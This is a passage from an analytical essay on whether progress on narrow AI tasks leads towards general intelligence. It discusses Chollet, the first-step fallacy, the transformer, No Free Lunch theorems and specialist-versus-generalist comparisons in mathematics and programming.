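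A bigger gap in the argument is that its premises are about how intelligent a machine is, while its conclusion is about how much progress a field has made. Researchers could learn how to build a smarter machine by working on a stupid one. Ruling this out requires showing that the lessons of narrow work don't carry over. Chollet argues this about chess. When Deep Blue won, he writes, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor the knowledge was any use beyond similar board games. Whether the same is true of other narrow work depends on the history of each case.

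### Can specialists add up to a mind?

One might hope to build a general intelligence by collecting enough narrow ones. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers think simply bundling special-purpose systems together won't work. Their reasons amount to this:

1. General intelligence means bringing many abilities to bear together on a new problem.
2. Researchers build specialised systems separately and don't design them to help each other.
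3. Connecting the systems afterwards does not make them work together in the way a new problem requires.
4. Therefore, a field that keeps producing better specialists is not getting nearer to general intelligence.

In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) imagines a medical program that prescribes an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. If we added an excellent bicycle-repair program, it could handle the case, but neither program could determine which of them should. A third program that made that choice would need a good deal of knowledge about both bicycles and illness. Goertzel calls the missing ability "cognitive synergy", in which different mental processes actively help each other when one of them gets stuck.

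Moravec nevertheless expected researchers to combine robotics with conventional AI. He thought robotics would work upwards from perception and movement while conventional AI perfected reasoning. He predicted robots with fixed programs between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn from reward and punishment by 2020, and robots that rehearse their actions in a simulated world by 2030. In the 2030s, engineers would combine such a robot with a reasoning program to make a machine with most human abilities.

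He also proposed a way to join them. Connecting a camera directly to a reasoning program is hopeless, because the program needs a few clear facts and the camera produces a lot of noisy data. But a robot that simulates its surroundings already has a clear description of them, such as that the knife is on the worktop, which a reasoning program can use. This answers the third premise well because it explains where the cooperation would come from. The philosopher Stevan Harnad had objected in 1990 that symbols get their meaning from perception, so a reasoning system built without perception would have nothing to connect its symbols to.

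The 2005 blog post suggests a more mundane reason why narrow systems were never combined. Researchers who connect other people's systems have trouble saying what they contributed themselves, and colleagues regard the work as inferior, "even if it might be exactly what is needed". If that's right, the field's failure to combine narrow systems by 2012 was weak evidence that they couldn't be combined, since few researchers had a reason to try.

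Designing the whole mind at once has not been an easy solution either. Voss and Jovanović favour "cognitive architectures", designs that try to include all the structures a mind needs from the start. They admit that after a few decades none has shown enough commercial promise for wide use, partly because the designs are far too modular. Developers eventually joined vision to language mostly through a third approach, training a single network on both text and images. This fits the belief that abilities have to develop together, but it conflicts with the belief that mainstream AI could never combine them.

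### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen." If little John has just been looking for his toy box, the pen is a playpen. A reader knows this because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel saw no way for a computer to have all the knowledge like this that translation needs.

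He argued that getting from nothing to a poor translation is usually much easier than getting from a poor translation to a good one, but that people who see a machine do something badly for the first time tend to assume most of the work is over. He called this assumption the fallacy of the first step. In a discussion of one of McCarthy's papers, which appears in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), he found the gap between the programme and its execution so enormous that he doubted even the first step had been taken.

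The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the idea to AI as a whole, as Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recounts. In his version the fallacy is to imagine a continuum with real AI at the far end, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as movement along it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. As an argument about narrow AI, it runs:

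1. Success at a limited task shows that a method works for that task.
2. It is evidence of progress towards general intelligence only if no obstacle of a different kind lies in between.
3. Nobody has shown that there is no such obstacle, and common sense looks like one.
4. Therefore, success at limited tasks is not evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

This is a good argument against complacency, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. If we don't know whether a path leads to the goal, we can't conclude that it doesn't. The monkey example is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees stop growing. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres in 1926, which is lower than many monkeys had climbed. An observer who compared only heights would have missed the difference between the two methods, which lies in what limits each one.

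Knowing about the fallacy in 2021 would not have helped anyone pick out which of Mitchell's own examples would matter. She lists three systems that people had hailed as first steps: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In hindsight she seems right about the first two, since almost nothing in today's general-purpose models descends from them. But ChatGPT ran on a refined version of GPT-3 when it came out in late 2022.

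### Can developers buy skill?

Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency leads to another argument:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as far as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data.
2. Doing so need not make the system any better at unfamiliar tasks.
3. Therefore, high skill at a known task does not show general intelligence, and raising that skill is not progress towards it.

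To show that the second premise is true, he describes a very simple learner. It stores a huge table of situations from a video game, with a good action beside each one. When it plays, it finds the entry most similar to the current situation and takes the action listed there. Given unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game, but it would still have barely any ability to deal with something new, because more data makes the table longer without improving the rule for using it.

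Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. The system had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Mitchell makes a related point about language benchmarks. By 2021 the best programs outscored people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding", and headlines duly announced that computers were better readers than humans. Often the programs had found statistical shortcuts to the right answers. The names, she argues, described what researchers hoped the tests would measure. (Drew McDermott had made fun of the same habit in 1976, advising a colleague who called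 part of his program UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything.)

The claim that developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like holds for games, because a simulator can produce unlimited practice data, but it is weaker for tasks such as driving. Chollet himself notes that 30 million driving situations were not enough to teach a neural network to drive by the most straightforward training method. When situations that nobody has recorded keep arising, training data can't supply the whole skill, so a system that copes must be generalising to some extent. Some narrow skills are therefore better evidence of generalisation than others, and skill at Dota 2 is among the weakest.

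One of his supporting facts is also out of date. In 2019 he wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had no applications outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, a system that searches for ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends. AlphaTensor found methods that need fewer steps than the best previously known. This is evidence that AlphaZero's designers learned something from board games that they could use elsewhere, but not that AlphaZero was intelligent, since people had to adapt it.

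### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of the field often reply that critics keep changing the test. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts. People call this the AI effect. Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) cites it against Minsky, using chess as an example. In the 1960s people said computers would never beat humans at chess because chess requires intelligence. When computers started winning regularly in the 1980s, people no longer counted winning at chess as a sign of intelligence.

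This reply is fair against anyone who named chess as the test, as many people had. Newell wrote in 1973 that chess was known to involve planning, evaluation, means-ends analysis and several varieties of learning, and researchers assumed that a program would need these too. They were wrong, and a critic who shared the assumption should say so. But if chess takes less general ability than the critic had thought, a winning chess program is weaker evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Changing the test was therefore a reasonable response to what Deep Blue had shown.

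Saying that critics keep changing their standard for intelligence does not answer a critic whose standard has stayed the same. Minsky wanted a machine with the common sense of a young child, and no chess program had that before or after 1997. Chollet thinks the AI effect rests on a confusion between the intelligence of the researchers who wrote a program and the program itself. In his view, no single task can show that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is to learn many new tasks.

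It's reasonable to ask critics to name their test in advance, since a critic who never says what would change his mind can't be proved wrong. Bar-Hillel named one, the sentence about the box and the pen, and Chollet named another when he published ARC in 2019. Current language models easily interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence, so he was wrong about what computers could do, though perhaps right that the programs of his day were not about to do it.

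### The transformer

The claim that narrow work brings no general progress is easiest to test on the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, which eight researchers built at Google for translation.

The best translation programs of the time were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. This made them slow, since they couldn't process the tenth word before the ninth, and it made connecting distant words hard. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." A recurrent network reading from the left reads "bank" several words before "river", the word that shows which kind of bank is meant. A transformer compares every word with every other word directly, and can do so all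 at once.

For each word the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query describes what the word is looking for, roughly speaking, and the key describes what a word has to offer. Multiplying the query for "bank" by the key for "river" gives a score for how relevant "river" is to "bank". The network turns the scores into weights and uses them to take an average of the values, which becomes its new description of "bank". For all the words together, this is

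$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per word. $QK^{T}$ is the table of scores. $d_k$ is the length of each key, and dividing the scores by its square root stops them from getting so large that the network has trouble learning. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, then repeats the process in further layers.

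Vaswani and colleagues trained one version of the transformer on about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and another on 36 million English–French pairs. The larger models took three and a half days to train on a single machine with eight graphics processors. On the standard English–German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier score was 26.4, from a group of models combined, which took about three times as much computation to train.

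A two-point gain on a benchmark for one task is an ordinary narrow success, but the paper also reports a test on a second task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. Specialists had spent decades writing programs for this. Uszkoreit writes that the translation network, with little adaptation, beat all but one of the previously proposed methods, and that Google had already started to apply the design to images and video.

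In 2018 OpenAI built its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model from the half of the transformer that writes the translation. That half produces one word at a time by looking at the words before it, and OpenAI trained it to continue ordinary text instead of using paired sentences. Larger versions followed, and by GPT-3, according to the technology site TechSpot, the effect of scale had become impossible to ignore. Within a few years, programs that write code and discuss tax law were based on a method for translating German.

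This refutes the sweeping version of the claim, that work on narrow problems contributes nothing to general systems. Language models are arguably progress towards general intelligence. They get results in far more kinds of environment than Deep Blue did, which is what Legg and Hutter's measure rewards, and they can pick up some new tasks from a few examples, which is closer to what Chollet wants. The transformer's history also counts against a test that Voss and Jovanović propose, under which research is directed at AGI only if it is an identified step in a detailed plan for achieving it. The transformer was not part of any such plan, so anyone using the test to decide which work would matter would have overlooked the most useful step of the decade.

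Wang and Goertzel's statement holds up better because it was about the record up to 2012. They could have been right that nothing had clearly come of narrow research by then, even if they were wrong to suspect that nothing ever would.

This case is still consistent with the view that a better translation score is not in itself a step towards general intelligence. The 2017 translator could only turn English into German or French, and a higher BLEU score did not make it more general. OpenAI later built broader systems on the same design by training them on enormous amounts of varied text instead of a single task.

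The transformer is also an example chosen in hindsight. For each narrow method that spread this far, there are many that did not, such as the chess knowledge in Deep Blue. Part of the reason is that nothing in the transformer's formula is specific to German, or even to language, while Deep Blue's method of scoring positions was entirely about chess. A narrow project seems more likely to help general AI when little of its design is specific to the task. The parsing result was an early sign that this was true of the transformer, which the translation score could not provide.

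The task probably mattered too. Bar-Hillel thought good machine translation was impossible because it needs knowledge of the whole world. If he was right that it needs such knowledge, then translation is narrow only in its output, and serious work on it, unlike work on chess, required a method that could absorb knowledge about almost anything.

### The same charge against language models

Voss and Jovanović also apply their argument to GPT models, which they thought extremely unlikely to become AGI with minor improvements. Their two main reasons were that the models work by statistical association and so "fundamentally lack robust reasoning", and that they stop learning when their training ends, whereas an intelligent system has to keep learning in real time. Training a network further on new material can also make it worse at tasks it had already learned, a problem known as catastrophic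 forgetting.

Others made similar arguments in 2025 and 2026. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from their own experience. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long held that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI system.

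The 2023 claim about reasoning has not lasted. Language models have won olympiad medals and then proved new theorems, and loose association is not enough to complete a long proof. Critics can still say that the models' reasoning is unreliable in places or unlike ours, but that is a different and much milder criticism.

Chollet's position was easier to test. In 2019 he thought that current neural networks could generalise only to situations close to their training data, and he meant the ARC puzzles to expose this limit. Early language models did score close to zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76 percent on a hidden set of the puzzles, and Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not. He did not accept that it was AGI, and the following year he and his colleagues released a harder version. Chollet had wanted to measure how *efficiently*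 a system learns, and o3 used a great deal of computing on each puzzle, so this was not quite another case of moving the goalposts, though a defender of the field might call it one. But he had also allowed in his 2019 paper that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, as o3 did in 2024.

The objection about continual learning is much stronger. A typical language model can use new information during a conversation, and some products save notes for it to reread later, but the network generally doesn't change after training. Good enough notes may make this unimportant for most jobs, but some skills may be impossible to write down. Sutton and LeCun believe the limitation is fundamental, and nothing so far has shown that they are wrong.

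Even if they are right, language models may still help researchers build AGI. Voss and Jovanović expect carefully checked answers from language models to be extremely valuable in training an AGI, because it will need a massive amount of general knowledge and the models already contain it.

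## Must a specialist beat a generalist?

LeCun doubts that language models will reach general intelligence, and he also thinks general intelligence is the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that a system focused on one task will typically beat one that must also handle unrelated tasks. If this were always true, a general system could never replace a narrow one by outperforming it at its own task.

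### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues start with people. They think human intelligence seems general to us only because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Walking feels easy to us and is hard for computers, because our ancestors' survival depended on it and never depended on chess. (People call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist.)

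Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI to specialise for the same reason animals and companies do. An animal that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one. The researchers expect users to drop AI systems that are too expensive or inaccurate, just as companies that perform too poorly in their market disappear. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold.

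They do want AI to learn many things. Their proposed goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, and they leave open what counts as useful. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and from world models, which let a system simulate the effects of its actions.

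SAI is close to what many people mean by AGI, and it would meet Shanahan's definition, which is based on the ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most like Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system general. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general", and the rest is about their view that the system that has learned to predict protein shapes shouldn't also be the one that folds the laundry.

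### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun had made the argument about people more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, saying that general intelligence does not exist and calling the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which covers every computable environment.

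Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program given enough time and memory. He concluded that their architecture can, in principle, learn anything computable. LeCun had said that people "suck" at chess because they can't remember enough positions to search through them. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

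Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are not general in either sense. They doubt that brains are roughly Turing machines, but argue that even if this were true, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Neither a brain nor a computer can learn to solve most possible problems. A question with a hundred yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible cases, and most rules for answering it follow no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising all 10³⁰ answers. Nobody would want a system to do this. A system can be good at nearly all the problems people care about even if it fails at nearly all possible problems.

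Hassabis's argument about Turing machines isn't much better. The ability to run any program is common, and some very simple machines would have it with unlimited memory. Those machines don't learn by themselves, so this ability can't be what makes a brain intelligent. His point about inventing chess is stronger because it is evidence of what brains can do with the resources they actually have.

The two men disagreed less about the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said current systems are "nowhere near" it.

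### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when we average over every possible problem. A search method here is a rule that looks at one input, sees its value, and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next input. It never looks at the same input twice. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

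$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $f$ is a problem, meaning a function that gives each input a value, and the sum covers all possible problems. The method evaluates $m$ inputs, and $d_m^y$ is a particular list of $m$ values, in the order the method finds them. $P$ is the probability that the method finds that list. If the method isn't random, $P$ is either 0 or 1, so each side of the equation counts the problems on which a method finds the list.

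Suppose there are three inputs, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. We want to find 1s but can look at only two inputs. Rule A always looks at input 1 and then input 2. Rule B starts at input 3. If it finds a 1 there, it looks at the neighbouring input 2 next, and otherwise it looks at input 1.

| Values of inputs 1, 2, 3 | Rule A finds | Rule B finds |
|---|---|---|
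| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Over the eight problems, each rule produces each of the four possible lists exactly twice, as the theorem requires, and finds eight 1s in total. Rule B gains nothing by reacting to what it finds, because when all eight problems are equally likely, the value of one input gives no information about the value of another.

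A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no questions, every learner correctly classifies half of the cases it hasn't seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use this to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains. Goldfeder and colleagues argue similarly that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem well.

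### Why the theorem doesn't settle the question

The theorem averages over all possible problems, and real problems are not a random sample of these. Suppose the inputs in the example are rising temperatures and a 1 means that water boils, so the values never fall from input 1 to input 3. That leaves four of the eight problems: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. Rule B finds five 1s across these four problems, and Rule A finds three.

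Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes exactly when the tie holds for a set of equally likely problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling any problem's values among the inputs always gives a problem that is also in the set. The four boiling problems fail this test, because shuffling 0, 0, 1 can give 0, 1, 0, which is not one of the four. Of the 255 sets you can form from the eight problems, only 15 pass. For larger problems the share becomes negligible, and Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to pass.

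David Wolpert doesn't think all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes that assumption as a tool for proving other results. But he and Macready warned in 1997 that the existence of structure doesn't by itself justify choosing a particular method. Someone has to know what the structure is and choose a method that fits it. If the values in the example never rose from input 1 to input 3, Rule A would win by five 1s to four.

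This leads to the old philosophical problem of how to justify expecting unseen cases to resemble seen ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses Wolpert's demand for a formal justification and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's reply. Schurz thinks treating all problems as equally likely is itself a strong bias, because it amounts to being certain in advance that the world is irregular.

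Whoever is right, the theorem is as much a problem for specialists as for generalists. A program that predicts protein shapes has to assume that new proteins behave like the ones it learned from. It would do no better than guessing if its results were averaged over every logically possible biology. The theorem implies that a successful system needs assumptions that fit its problems, and these could be broad enough to fit a great many problems.

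Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose one such assumption, that real data tend to have short descriptions. (Legg and Hutter's formula builds in a similar preference.) To test how widely this applies, they rearranged tables of data on subjects like airline delays as images and trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure for the networks to use, but the networks still generalised well. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3 is strongly biased towards simple sequences of numbers, and that language models have some of this bias even before training.

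These results explain how one learner can do well on very different problems, but they don't show that it matches a learner designed for each. If different problems do need different learners, a general system could still include several, test them on part of the data and keep the best. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing this way causes little overfitting, even with many candidates.

### When tasks help or hurt each other

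Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. They present this as another way of stating the theorem, but it is a separate argument, and it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others.

Training on one task can make a system worse at another. This is called negative transfer, and it happens either because the tasks compete for the network's limited capacity or because they push its internal numbers in opposite directions. For example, suppose a network has a single adjustable number, and one task works best when the number is 1 while another works best when it is 3. If the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best value, a network that has to do both will settle on 2, with an error of 1 on each. The error would be zero with two specialists,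 or with one larger network that had a separate number for each task and could tell the tasks apart.

Positive transfer is the opposite, an improvement on one task from training on others. Suppose a specialist estimates a quantity by averaging noisy measurements, and its expected squared error is 1 divided by the number of measurements. A generalist has no measurements of that quantity but has millions of a related one that differs from it by 0.2, so its squared error is about 0.2², or 0.04. If the specialist has only 4 measurements, its error is 0.25 and the generalist does much better. They tie at 25 measurements, and at 100 the specialist wins with an error of 0.01.

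We should expect specialists to do best on tasks with plenty of task-specific data, and generalists to do best where such data are scarce. A generalist could also add the specialist's measurements to its own knowledge, which is roughly the idea behind fine-tuning.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some general-purpose models reduce the conflict between tasks by using only part of the network for each input. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called "experts". A small component called the router selects a few of them based on the input. A model with 64 experts might use only 4 for a given word, so it can store a lot without running every expert each time.

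Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an acknowledgment that sharing everything doesn't work, and say these models achieve their best performance "through internal specialization". *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats these models as general. Once training ends, the experts and the router are fixed, and the router responds only to the text, without a separate task label. The whole model is therefore a single fixed function, unlike a set of models fine-tuned for separate jobs.

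Both descriptions are accurate, but these models count as general for the question of replacement. A company trains and sells one model, and its customers never choose an expert. Training also determines what each expert does, so nobody has to design one for chemistry.

The design also weakens the case against generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a protein specialist if it specialised internally, for instance by routing different inputs to different parts of the model. So their argument applies mainly to generalists that share all their parameters across tasks, which many large models don't do.

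### A theorem in favour of generalists

Dalla Riva also proves a theorem about when a generalist can match specialists. The theory treats a language model as a way of sorting possible states of the world into groups. The model can make different predictions for states in different groups, but it has to treat states in the same group alike. Its lowest achievable error in predicting the next word is then

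$$L_D^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + \Delta_D$$

$D$ is the mix of text on which we judge the model, $Y$ is the next word, $C$ is the text before it, and $W$ is the state of the world. $H(Y \mid C, W)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the state of the world exactly. $\Delta_D$, which is never negative, is the excess error from grouping together states that require different predictions.

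If a generalist has zero excess error on an equal mix of several tasks, it has zero excess error on each of them. To achieve this on the mix, the generalist must separate every pair of states that any of the tasks requires it to separate, so no specialist can do better on its own task.

A specialist may treat two states as the same when the difference between them matters only to other tasks. Suppose a warehouse program treats two painkillers as the same item because they come in identical boxes, and someone then asks it about doses. Its excess error on these questions is at least the combined frequency of the two drugs multiplied by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the right predictions for them differ. If each drug comes up in 10 percent of cases and the right next word for one is never right for the other, the divergence is 1 bit, and the program's error is at least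 0.2 bits per prediction higher than that of a generalist with no excess error.

Dalla Riva calls this result "generalist advantage", but the generalist only ties on the specialist's own task. It wins on tasks the specialist wasn't built for, which people wouldn't normally use the specialist to do. The advantage matters when a job turns out to be broader than the specialist's designers expected, as with the warehouse program.

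The condition of zero excess error is also very hard to meet. A generalist will have some excess error unless it has enough capacity to keep apart all the states that any task distinguishes. Even if it has that capacity, the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will teach it to keep those states apart, or that it will make the best use of the distinctions it has learned. Dalla Riva's experiments support the less surprising half of the theorem. Tiny models trained on English, French and German did worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script.

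Another result in the same paper favours specialists. Suppose training penalises complexity, so that a model keeps a distinction only if it improves predictions by more than the penalty for including it. In an equal mix of 100 tasks, a distinction that matters to only one task improves a generalist's average prediction by a hundredth as much as it improves the predictions of a specialist in that task. The generalist might therefore drop a distinction that the specialist would keep. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that real training follows this rule exactly, but the rule seems a better guide to real generalists than the assumption that they have no excess error.

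### Unequal budgets

The argument from limited resources compares a specialist and a generalist with the same resources, but developers may spend far more on the generalist. As an invented example, suppose that the error on a task halves whenever the computing used for it grows tenfold, that a specialist trained with 1 unit of computing gets 16 percent of cases wrong, and that training on one task does not affect performance on another.

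| System | Total computing | Computing per task | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Generalist with 100 tasks | 1 | 0.01 | 64% |
| Generalist with 100 tasks | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| Specialist | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

With equal computing, the specialist easily beats the generalist, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict. But a generalist with a thousand times as much computing has half the error of the small specialist, even though it divides that computing among a hundred tasks and learning one doesn't help with the others. If learning one task did help with others (positive transfer), the generalist could win with less computing.

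A specialist with the same thousand units would be better than either, but its developer could recover the cost only from customers with that one need, while the generalist's developer can sell to customers with a hundred different needs. Large specialist budgets therefore make the most sense for very valuable tasks. The specialist's advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling, because if both systems make almost no mistakes, specializing further gains very little.

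A developer can build a strong specialist with less compute by fine-tuning the generalist. The new system starts with the generalist's thousand units of training and adds more on its one task, so it may well beat the original model at that task. Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly call this a win for specialisation. But most of the specialist's ability would come from general training, and its developer would need a new generalist each time the old one fell behind.

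### Why both sides claim the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument about computing budgets. Richard Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then held the programs back. In chess, programs based on human understanding of the game lost to programs that used massive search. In a DARPA speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton thinks researchers should instead build in search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

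He also explains that researchers keep making the mistake because they work as if computing power were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But massively more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A comparison using today's computing power can therefore favour a method that will soon be outperformed.

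Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but do not read it as a prediction that large general-purpose models will overtake specialists. They distinguish knowledge of a domain from concentration on it. As computing grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

Their reading fits Sutton's own examples, some of which, such as Deep Blue, were extremely narrow systems. The lesson is about general *methods*, namely search and learning, which can produce a chess program as well as a chatbot.

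But the lesson does take away one of the specialists' traditional advantages, their expert knowledge. MYCIN was useful because it contained knowledge that a general program lacked. If such knowledge matters less as computing grows, specialists have to rely more on better data or more computing for their task, and a rich enough developer of general models may match them on both. Cheaper computing helps specialists too, though, and a team that uses an enormous amount of it to train a system for one task follows Sutton's advice as closely as a team training a general-purpose model.

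## Where have general-purpose models overtaken specialised systems?

General-purpose models have overtaken specialised systems in olympiad mathematics, contest programming, financial text analysis and some kinds of robot control. In law the lead has changed several times, and in medicine the two largest comparisons contradict each other. Most of the specialised systems in these comparisons were language models that a company had trained further on one subject. Such a system has to outperform both the model it was built from and the next general model released.

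### Mathematics

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two purpose-built systems on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof, which was trained with a method based on AlphaZero's, searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

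A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit. The 2025 problems were different, so 28 and 35 aren't strictly comparable. But ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a specialised system that writes proofs in Lean, also attempted the 2025 problems, and it took three days to score 30 points, a silver medal.

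Google's winning system was a version of its general model Gemini, with extra training on mathematical reasoning and some general hints about approaching olympiad problems. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning system that it had not built for the contest. So at least one had some specialised preparation, though far less than AlphaProof.

General-purpose models have since gone well beyond school olympiads. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. He guided the approach at first but fell well behind Claude near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant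 subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with an argument found by an unreleased internal model. Claude is general-purpose by any ordinary standard, since people also use it to write emails and software, but outsiders can't tell how much mathematical training Anthropic gave its internal version. Both proofs still went through a proof checker, which is a narrow program.

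### Programming

OpenAI compared a specialist with a generalist from its own laboratory in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and turned it into a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. First it trained o1 further on hard programming problems. Then its engineers designed a procedure for using the result:

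1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run the programs on them, and group together the programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and the results of the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking the best groups first and starting with the hardest subtask.

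o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points at the contest, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored about 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, at each step of specialisation.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
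| The same, discarding programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full procedure (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

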